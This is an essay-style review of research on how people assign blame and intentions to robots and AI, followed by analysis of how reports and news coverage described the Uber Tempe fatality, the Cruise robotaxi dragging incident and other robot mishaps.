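The students believed that the robot in front of them had just cost them real money, which makes this better evidence than most answers to a questionnaire. But Robovie also told students that it was responsible for the decision, a step the manual lists as "claiming responsibility", and this may have increased the blame they gave it. People might also blame a vending machine more if it kept their coins and then announced that it was responsible. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* asks whether the robot's error was a wilful deception or a malfunction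 for which some human was responsible. A student who suspected a malfunction could still have given Robovie a little of the blame, so we can't tell from the 65 per cent figure how many thought it had meant to cheat them.

### Different expectations of robots and people

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants considered a version of the trolley problem in which either a person or a robot could save several people by causing the death of one. They expected the robot more strongly than the person to make the sacrifice, and blamed the robot more than the person for doing nothing. They blamed the person more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

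*Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants, covering automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People put more blame on agents that had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine. This can be reconciled with the previous result if people sometimes apply different norms to robots. If they think a robot ought to make the sacrifice but a person need not, only the robot breaks a norm by doing nothing.

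There may be no general answer to whether people blame robots more or less than humans. For example, someone who thinks a delivery cart should never touch anything might blame it for a scrape she would forgive in a porter.

### What the robot knew

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether a robot's knowledge affects how much people blame it. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many people ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of the 513 people in the analysis read one of the 12 versions, an average of about 43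 people per version.

What Jarvis knew made by far the biggest difference. It accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in blame that the other factors left unexplained, while the kind of agent accounted for about 4 per cent. For ratings of how wrong the action was, knowledge accounted for 19 per cent and the kind of agent for almost nothing. People agreed to a similar extent that the employee, the company and the robot had known about the pollution.

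That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the story included the words "Jarvis knows this". Anyone who disagreed was contradicting the text, as with the caption about Ellis's lie. The effect on blame is more informative, because people could accept everything in the story without blaming a robot more for harm it knew about.

The bystander used the word "want", though, and Stuart and Kneer didn't vary what Jarvis wanted. An agent can knowingly do something while wishing it wouldn't happen, as a dentist does whenever she gives an injection that she knows will hurt. Stuart and Kneer reasoned that this combination usually makes no sense, but their participants also seem to have separated knowledge from desire. They were more willing to say that Jarvis wanted the pollution when he knew about it, but even then their average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale. People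 could therefore blame a robot for what it knew without thinking that it wanted any harm.

Stuart and Kneer were also surprised that participants blamed the robot less when the pollution made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm, since people usually blame one another more when the outcome is worse. Perhaps, once somebody is hurt, people start looking for a human who is really responsible. Or perhaps blame is partly an attempt to teach, and a near miss is a good time to do it. If the effect is real, people will blame robots least in the cases most likely to reach a court. But it may well be chance, because nobody had predicted it and the analysis included many comparisons. It only just reached statistical significance when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and fell short when it didn't (*p* = 0.078).

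Malle's group had suggested that people blame robots more for some decisions that lead to harm because they don't accept the same justifications from a robot. Stuart and Kneer couldn't confirm that people blame robots more, but their story is a poor test of the idea. Most people understand the justification of a person who can't bring himself to kill a stranger, but Jarvis, in their story, had no comparable justification because he only wanted more potatoes.

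### An AI with a dog and a guitar

Researchers can also test the effect of mental states by making the same machine seem to have more or less of a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo first asked 180 people about real-life kinds of AI wrongdoing, such as photo software that labels African Americans as gorillas. Participants divided responsibility, in percentages, among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They also rated how much mind they saw in the AI on a seven-point scale, and each extra point was associated with almost 4 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. Because this was only a correlation, Joo then ran two experiments.

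In the first of these, 163 people read about software that wrongly favoured people of high status for vaccination or censored important news. Some of them read a version that described the software as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who has a dog and likes hiking and *Star Wars*. They rated the AI about 0.7 points more at fault on a seven-point scale than the others did, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 1.2. They didn't rate the company, the programmers or the government significantly less at fault, and if anything rated them more at fault.

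The other experiment used an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The 101 participants gave the AI a larger share of the responsibility, and the company a smaller one, when the AI was named Tony, had "situational awareness", could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Each difference was about a third of a standard deviation. Joo reports both as significant, but used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-tailed tests would give a *p* of about 0.09 for each. The two differences are also not independent, because the shares had to add up to 100 per cent and a larger share for the AI left less for everyone else.

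These experiments give reasonable support to the idea that an AI gets more blame when it seems to have a mind, but weaker support to the idea that anyone else is blamed less as a result. They don't isolate the effect of beliefs and wants. As in Waytz and colleagues' car experiment, any part of the description could have been responsible, including details such as a favourite film, which have little to do with who gets a vaccine. In all three studies, the AI also received less of the blame than the humans did, however it was described.

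### Accidents that look deliberate

Stuart and Kneer's participants knew from the story whether Jarvis was aware of the pollution, but witnesses to an accident often have to guess such things. People tend to read ambiguous behaviour as deliberate, which psychologists call intentionality bias. For example, "he broke the window" sounds like something he meant to do.

Zerka's dissertation, *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (2023), adapted a test of this bias for robots. Zerka compared people's judgements of humans with their judgements of robots that had few or many human features, and put some participants under time pressure to strengthen the bias. A further study used priming to try to counter the impression given by each robot's appearance. When the behaviour was ambiguous, the bias was as strong for robots as for humans, or stronger.

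Zerka suggests that people read intentions into robots because they think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine, set up by somebody to do what it does. This would also help to explain why students rated a conscious goal as a more plausible cause of a broken glass when Ellis the cook was a robot. If people read intentions into robots only because robots remind them of humans, the bias should be weaker for robots than for humans.

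People can mean different things when they call a robot's action deliberate. If a robot cart hits a box and a witness says it must have been on purpose, she may mean that programmed machines don't have accidents, and the purpose she has in mind could be the programmer's. A second witness might use the same words to mean that the cart wanted to damage the box. The first witness will want to talk to the engineer, but both would get the same score on a questionnaire that covers only whether the collision was intentional.

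### A napkin and a candle

An accident with no robot in it can show the effect of wording by itself. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) wrote two accounts of a restaurant fire, both involving Mrs Smith. In one, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth", and in the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The first wording is agentive, meaning that a person is the subject of a verb for what happened to the object.

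Students who read the agentive account blamed Mrs Smith more and would have made her pay $247 more of the $1,500 damage. Both differences were about half a standard deviation. In a second study, participants also learned how much an independent panel had blamed her. They charged her more when the panel blamed her more, but agentive wording still added about $150. In a third study, participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some also watched a video of it.

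| Study | Participants | Judgement | Agentive | Non-agentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Blame, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 4.01 |
| Restaurant fire | 236 | Damages | $935 | $689 |
| Fire, with the panel's rating | 179 | Damages | $731 | $578 |
| Super Bowl | 589 | Timberlake's share of blame | 39% | 30% |
| Super Bowl | 581 | Timberlake's fine | $88,818 | $57,989 |

The wording had about the same effect whether people saw the video before reading, after reading, or not at all. It didn't change how much they blamed Jackson.

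The two accounts of the fire give slightly different information, since "the candle toppled" leaves open the possibility that the table was wobbly. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that grammar alone determines how people assign blame. The video makes this objection less serious, but six seconds of film don't show what Timberlake intended, and "he unfastened a snap" suggests that he did it on purpose.

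A speaker's choice of verb is also evidence of what the speaker believes. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to use agentive verbs. So a listener who hears "she ignited the napkin" and blames Mrs Smith may have reasonably inferred that the speaker blames her.

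The effect has held up in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated both fire studies with a large sample of Americans and got the original results. *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019) also found the effect among undergraduates. In Croatian, Tonković and colleagues found a smaller effect on blame and none on the financial penalty. Posavec's *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame* tested other accidents in Croatian and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on the penalty in any.

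### When the subject of the verb is a machine

Agentive wording about a robot makes the machine the subject of the sentence. If this wording increases blame for robots as it does for people, readers should blame the cart more after "the cart hit the box" than after "the box got knocked over", and perhaps blame the engineer less.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) reports an experiment that used two versions of a story about Dr. A.I., a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In the agentive version, the chatbot "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew" about users, and "made an error". In the other version, a company created the chatbot and designed it to provide good advice from the company's data, and the chatbot generated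 the recommendation. The 122 students included in the analysis rated each party's responsibility out of 100.

| Average responsibility | Agentive version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

These averages show almost no effect, and the small difference for the company is in the opposite direction from the one expected. But they don't rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the effect of agentive wording on the AI's responsibility runs from a decrease of 12 points to an increase of 13.

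Petersen and Almor say that averages summarize the ratings poorly because the ratings bunch at a few values, so they use a model based on the order of the ratings instead. In that model, students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible in the agentive version (*p* = 0.032), but more experienced students didn't. They also conclude that agentive wording made all the students hold the company less responsible. This is hard to accept because the model lets the effect of wording depend on experience, and a single figure for wording in such a model generally applies only at one level of experience. The title of their paper is stronger than these results justify.

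The two versions also differ in several ways. One has mental verbs such as "tried" and "knew", and the other puts the company at the front of the story, so even a clear effect wouldn't have shown that the mental verbs caused it. Petersen (2025), in a later dissertation that also used eye-tracking, reports that agentive wording can raise the responsibility people give an AI for both good and bad outcomes. This is more encouraging for the general idea.

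There is less evidence about robots with bodies. Petersen and Almor describe a 2022 study by Kopp, Baumgartner and Kinkel, in which factory workers read either that the robot Paul "waits patiently" during the lunch break or that somebody had switched the UR-5 to idle mode. The workers who read about Paul saw the robot as more humanlike. A year later, the same researchers failed to find this effect in technology students. This may be because the students knew more about robots, but the methods also differed. The findings concern how humanlike a robot seems, not how much people blame it, so neither study shows whether describing Paul as patient would reduce the blame on its manufacturer after an accident.

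More recent experiments on AI suggest that the way a description divides up a machine may affect what people see as the cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants considered an AI as two parts, a language model and a component that acts, and judged the acting component to be more of a cause. If the same holds for robots, a report that blames "the braking software" could leave a different impression from one that blames "the cart", even though the software is inside the cart.

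### From "it wanted to" to "it is to blame"

Someone persuaded by the wording that the cart wanted to get past the box might reason that getting past meant hitting the box, so the cart is to blame. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the cart did want to get past.

According to Stuart and Kneer, law and everyday morality usually require both a harmful action and a guilty state of mind for blame. The clearest kind of guilty mind includes both a desire to cause harm and the knowledge that one is causing it. Wanting to get past a box is not a desire to cause harm. A porter who rams the box out of spite and one who honestly thinks there is room both want to get past.

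A desire to cause harm isn't enough either. A toddler who pulls a cat's tail may want it to squeal and know that it will, but most people blame him much less than they would an adult, because he doesn't yet understand why hurting a cat is wrong. When discussing whether companies can deserve blame, Stuart and Kneer quote the philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, who say a moral agent must be able to act freely in some sense, and to recognise moral considerations and act on them. Björnsson and Hess add that it might also need to be capable of guilt and indignation.

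Nor is a bad desire always necessary, since whoever forgot to mop the corridor may deserve more blame than anybody else.

Responsiveness to reasons is the condition people could most easily test on a robot. A porter who learns that the box contains a patient's medicine will take more care, even if nobody has given him a rule about medicine. Learning what is in the box is impossible for the cart, whose only input is a distance. The planning robot would leave more room if a technician raised the penalty for passing near medicine, but only the technician would have understood the reason.

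Robots controlled by language models are a harder case. If someone tells such a robot in English what is in the box, it may well write that it will be careful and then take a wider path. To count this as responding to the reason, we would want to see the robot do the same for reasons its makers hadn't thought of, and to know that what it writes affects how it moves. Even then, people could disagree about whether it had understood why the medicine mattered, and more trials might not settle this because the disagreement is partly about what understanding is.

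The students argued with Robovie, saying it had miscounted, though it would have told them they had lost whatever they said. They may have thought the robot could listen and change its mind, but their arguing doesn't establish this. People also argue with referees who never change their minds, and McCarthy's computer user shouted at a terminal.

The traits that lead people to blame a robot may also differ from the traits that blame requires. *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*, in Neuroscience News, describes work by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, who argue that people may hold a machine more responsible if it seems autonomous, meaning that it acts without human input. The cart is autonomous in this sense, though it understands nothing.

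A bystander who defends the cart by saying "it didn't want to hit it" makes the same mistake as one who accuses it, because both treat the cart as something that could be blamed. We excuse people because we could have blamed them, so if the cart can't be blamed, it doesn't need an excuse.

### Whether people mean it

When people say that a robot is to blame, they might mean only that it was the cause, or that the fault lay somewhere inside it. People also say that they blame the weather, without holding it morally responsible.

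Stuart and Kneer tried to check whether people thought a robot could know things only in a loose sense. They asked people how much they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. People who thought robots knew things only loosely should have preferred the quotation marks or the talk of information for the robot but not for the employee. However, the pattern of answers was much the same for all three kinds of Jarvis.

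This is some evidence against the loose reading, but all four statements appeared on one screen, and participants could agree with every one of them. Someone who thinks robots "know" things only in a loose sense could easily have agreed that Jarvis knew, since the story had already used the word. Asking participants to pick the single best description would have been a harder test.

Some of the questions about blame are easier than others to read as questions about mere cause. Stuart and Kneer asked how much blame Jarvis "deserves", which is an odd thing to ask about a mere cause. Joo asked in one experiment how much the AI was "at fault", and Petersen and Almor asked how "responsible" it was. People also use those words for faulty brakes and icy roads. The most common rating of Dr. A.I.'s responsibility was 0, followed by 50 and then 100. Some students may have thought a program can't be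 responsible for anything, while others thought Dr. A.I. obviously was responsible because it recommended the cure. If so, they were answering different questions, and the average of 49 describes hardly anyone's view.

A better sign that people really blame a robot would be that they blame others less. People don't fully excuse a careless driver because an icy road was partly to blame. In their third study, Meier and colleagues found that blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less, whether the agents were humans or machines. This suggests that people treat a machine's blame and a human's as the same kind of thing. But it isn't conclusive, because a mere cause can also reduce blame. If the ice would have sent any driver off the road, this driver's carelessness matters less.

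Wasserziehr's *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* argues that AI cannot be morally responsible, and that treating it as if it were helps its creators avoid responsibility. Only the second claim depends on these experiments, and their support for it is patchy, since Joo found that the company's share of the blame fell only when the total had to be 100 per cent. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues more narrowly that human-like wording may be harmless in conversation but can blur responsibility in policy. Some legislation already refers to tools that "make" consequential decisions. Loose wording is riskier there, because the people who later apply the law may not know that it was loose.

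### Juries and injured people

A participant in one of these experiments reads a paragraph and chooses a number. Stuart and Kneer excluded people who answered the main task in less than 15 seconds, so some of those they kept may have taken only slightly longer. The paragraph also states as fact that Jarvis knew about the pollution, whereas the two sides in a trial might argue for days over what a machine detected and what its maker had been told.

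A jury also hears both sides describe the event, gets legal definitions from a judge and discusses the case as a group. Any of these might weaken an effect of wording. Wording still affected Fausey and Boroditsky's participants when they were given a panel's verdict, but each of them decided alone and had only one description of the event.

Fausey and Boroditsky also looked at the records of nearly 200,000 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Cases ended in a guilty verdict 76 per cent of the time when the records contained "broke it" and 70 per cent when they contained "it broke". The rates were 77 per cent for "burned it" and 57 per cent for "it burned". They point out that people may simply have used agentive verbs more often when the defendant was guilty. In a 2008 dispute over the title of a ballot measure, a Californian judge ruled that there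 is "nothing inherently argumentative or prejudicial about transitive verbs".

Real victims have more at stake than participants do. Joo notes that blaming a person risks accusing someone innocent, while blaming an AI carries no such risk, which makes the AI a convenient target. That is especially true in a questionnaire. Somebody with a broken leg and a hospital bill has a strong reason to look for a party that can pay, and the cart has no money. The students in Kahn and colleagues' study came closest to being victims, because they thought they had lost $20, but that is a small sum, and they gave their answers soon afterwards. We can learn little from their anger at Robovie about whom they would have blamed a month after a serious injury, with a lawyer asking who had set the braking distance.

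## Accident reports and news stories about robots

A lawyer needs a machine's records to find out who set its braking distance, and investigators can sometimes get those records after a serious accident. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, obtained the car's data. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of what the software did, to a tenth of a second. By the time it was published, journalists had been writing for a year and a half about what the car saw, thought and decided.

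### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Its software classified each detected object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", then used the object's earlier positions and what the investigators call its goal to predict where it would go. The software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as standing still. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only near a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing.

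So the software interpreted other road users by their goals, much as the bystander interprets the cart. This is what it made of Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays put |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays put |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stays put, or along the next lane |
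| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays put |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays put, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It needed at least two positions to calculate a speed, so after most of the changes it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the new label lasted, it predicted that the "vehicle" or "bicycle" would continue along its lane, although Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time.

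The NTSB is inconsistent about how much the missing crosswalk mattered. In one passage, the investigators write that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere they write that it could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and that it might still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's speed if the classification had not changed. If the second account is right, discarding her earlier positions did at least as much harm as the missing goal. Either way, the engineers had reason to expect people to cross there, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers reported occasionally meeting pedestrians away from crosswalks.

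### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software generated a plan to steer round the unknown object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the situation had become what Uber defined as an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard and the safety driver had a chance to take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not signal to the driver that the delay had begun.

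The car was then travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. The braking it needed to stop in that distance was

*v*²/2*d* = 19.3²/(2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s². The Tempe police found that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, so full braking at the start of the one-second delay might just have stopped it in time, although real brakes take a moment to build up force. After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if that would prevent the collision. It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

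Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so this is probably the best that Volvo's system could have done.

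### What the car "saw" and "decided"

The first reports understated what the car had detected, while later ones wrongly described its response as a choice. Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology’s Blind Spots* reported that the sensors "apparently did not detect the victim". Anyone who believed this would have wanted better sensors. In May 2018 the technology site The Information reported that the car had detected Herzberg. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, repeated the site's claim that the car had decided "it didn't need to react right away". The headline of BGR's *Self-Driving Uber Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Collision* added that the car "Chose To Ignore Her".

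The data contain no moment when the car had identified a woman in its path, could have stopped for her, and carried on. Without such a moment, the car can't have chosen to ignore her. For most of the approach, the software predicted that the object it had detected would stay out of the way. In the last 1.2 seconds, it classified Herzberg as a "bicycle" in the car's path, but a rule delayed braking. A reader who believes the car made a choice will look for what it preferred to Herzberg's life. Uber's engineers did have a preference of roughly that kind. Before the drive, they had chosen fewer false alarms over faster braking.

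The Daily Beast's *Woman Killed in Self-Driving Uber Accident Was Likely Ignored by Car* reported that the software "thought she was a 'false positive'", meaning a false alarm. This was partly right, since concern about false alarms explains the one-second delay. But the software had also been tracking a solid object for over four seconds and predicting the wrong path for it, whereas the article's wording suggests that it had classified her as something harmless, like a plastic bag. The two faults needed different repairs, and Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and separately phased out the delay. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

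Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) followed the NTSB's preliminary findings. "Saw pedestrian" is true in the sense that the car detected a pedestrian, though without recognising her as one. A person who had watched her for five seconds would have known that she was on foot and which way she was going. Readers who assume the same of the car will find its failure to stop either inexplicable or callous.

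The blog post *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* gives a more useful description: "the car wanted to brake but did not actuate the brakes". By McCarthy's standard this is fairly good anthropomorphism, because it would lead a mechanic to check the link between the planning software and the brakes, which was in fact blocked. But the description is wrong about the last fifth of a second, when the block had ended and the software still had no plan to brake hard.

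By late 2019, reporters had the full findings. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) comes much closer to describing the mechanism. The software had no category for jaywalkers, but a reader could still take the headline to mean that it had one and missed this pedestrian.

The investigators also use mental words, writing that the software "perceived" objects and "determined" that a collision was imminent. These words do little harm there because the report explains what they mean. For example, readers can find the figure of 7 m/s² for what it took for the system to "recognize an emergency situation," but someone who has only a headline can't look up what "decided" means.

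### The person in the driver's seat

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before, and took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before. She told the investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet computer, but the tablet's records didn't support this. The blogger who wrote that the car wanted to brake had accepted a similar account.

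Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. The Independent reported that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* states that she entered the plea in July 2023 and that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

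Vasquez may have become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This largely protects the technology and its makers. Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447.

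Whether this applies to Tempe depends first on how much control Vasquez had. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly, but Vasquez wouldn't have needed to if she had been looking at the road. In this respect Tempe is a poor example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez failed to do a real job that she could have done.

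Vasquez had much less control over the conditions that made her failure likely. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The investigators cite research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as the automation becomes more reliable. The software's design depended on her acting within one second, but it gave no alert when that second began.

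The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of risk as a contributing factor. Of the report's nineteen findings, two are about what Vasquez did, and eleven are about Uber's software, its management or its later changes. The report as a whole is therefore not a clear example of a crumple zone, though its ordering of the causes could suggest one. The criminal courts fit Elish's description better, because they punished only Vasquez. She may deserve some blame and still have received more than her share, and the case doesn't settle what her share was.

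The company can also try to direct the blame. A few days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla driver died when his car hit a divider near San Francisco. Meyer reports that Tesla publicly blamed the driver, saying he had known Autopilot was unreliable at that spot and relied on it anyway. The NTSB, which had warned Tesla not to make statements about the cause, removed the company from the investigation.

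Calling the driver careless and saying that the car "chose" to ignore a pedestrian make the same mistake, even though one blames a human and the other a machine. Both leave out whoever decided that the car should wait a second before braking.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi with no safety driver. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

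Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the lawyers' report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024) combined the two investigations into one timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

The robotaxi began tracking the woman 38 seconds before it hit her. It lost track of her about a second after the Nissan struck her, then detected her only now and then. It braked because its software detected something in the road ahead, but the software had not classified the object. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over, and the car began to do so about a twentieth of a second after stopping. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped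 for good only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarizes these causes fairly, then calls the car a "rogue driver-less vehicle". Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and the car pulled over, which is what its designers intended it to do after a minor collision. "Rogue" wrongly implies that the car had stopped doing what it was supposed to do. The designers needed to make it better at distinguishing a side impact from a person under the wheels, but a reader who thinks the car went rogue will want a better way to keep it under control.

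Koopman writes that the car behaved as if it were "forgetting" the pedestrian, and keeps the word in quotation marks. The word is a helpful description of a track that disappeared, and it fits Tempe as well. But it could mislead someone who expects a bump, a noise or the sight of a leg to remind the car, as it would a person. The robotaxi had evidence of all three kinds, but no part of its software combined it. Exponent's engineers conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A passer-by would expect the same of a car that "didn't want to hurt anyone", and may therefore kneel in front of the bumper to help.

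The most misleading phrase in the case is "minimal risk condition", which isn't a mental term. Engineers use it for the state that the car was designed to reach by pulling over. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that the risk is minimal. With a woman under the car, pulling over was close to the most dangerous thing it could have done. The term is a wishful mnemonic of the kind McDermott complained about.

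Cruise, by contrast, first said publicly that the car "braked aggressively to minimize the impact". By Koopman's timeline, the car sent its braking command a quarter of a second before it hit the woman and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph by the time of the impact. Most of the hard braking came afterwards. The phrase implies that the car had a purpose, and most readers would infer that it at least partly achieved it. Cruise later wrote that "this sequence of events caused serious injury", a statement whose subject is neither the car nor the company. Fausey and Boroditsky's participants blamed Mrs Smith less when the account described the candle as toppling by itself.

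But worst of all, Cruise's account omitted that the car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees knew this by the next morning. Cruise's representatives then met officials and, according to Quinn Emanuel, tried to show them a complete video and let it "speak for itself". In three of these meetings, poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing it properly, and the representatives didn't mention the dragging. Cruise employees said that the city's transport, police and fire departments saw the whole video without trouble that day and discussed the dragging fully with them. Journalists got a video that stopped before the robotaxi hit her. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting reports that their car, rather than the Nissan, had caused the accident.

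This is at least partly a company's investigation of itself. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM, and the lawyers acknowledge that they interviewed no regulators and couldn't be certain which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

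The Cruise car had no safety driver to blame, and the company's account centred on the driver of the Nissan. That was fair, because the driver had hit the woman first and fled, but it was incomplete. In the end Cruise itself suffered much of the damage. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine other executives were dismissed and the company lost 24 per cent of its workforce. Elish's idea would predict the opposite, although the penalties were more for concealing the dragging than for the software that caused it.

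### A finger, a staircase and a school street

In July 2022, a robot arm playing chess at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Some headlines made it sound like an attack by a robot annoyed at the boy for moving too quickly. Chess officials also said that he had hurried his move instead of waiting for the machine. Most likely, the arm closed on whatever was at the square where it expected a piece. A parent who thinks the robot lost its temper will tell a child to be polite to it, when the child needs a barrier or an arm that can't grip hard enough to break a bone. The officials' account also shifted blame for the machine's failure onto the boy because he was the nearest person.

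Two years later, a delivery robot belonging to the city council of Gumi in South Korea fell down a flight of stairs. A witness had reportedly seen it circling in one spot beforehand, and news outlets around the world ran headlines asking whether it had killed itself because of overwork. Many of the writers were obviously joking, but the joke still offers an explanation for the fall and draws attention away from whether the robot could detect the edge of a stair. Andon Labs' robot also fell down the stairs, and its language model's mistake about where it was could explain the fall without supposing that the robot was unhappy.

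A humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree became famous in 2025 for thrashing its arms and legs while it hung from a support. Its owners explained that they had been running a whole-body control program while its feet were off the ground. Such a program presumably relies on the floor to push back, so with no floor its corrections achieve nothing and it keeps making more. Many viewers thought the robot had gone berserk, a word that suggests it was angry with the people around it and might have come after them. It was dangerous, but only within reach of its limbs, and cutting the power would end the danger.

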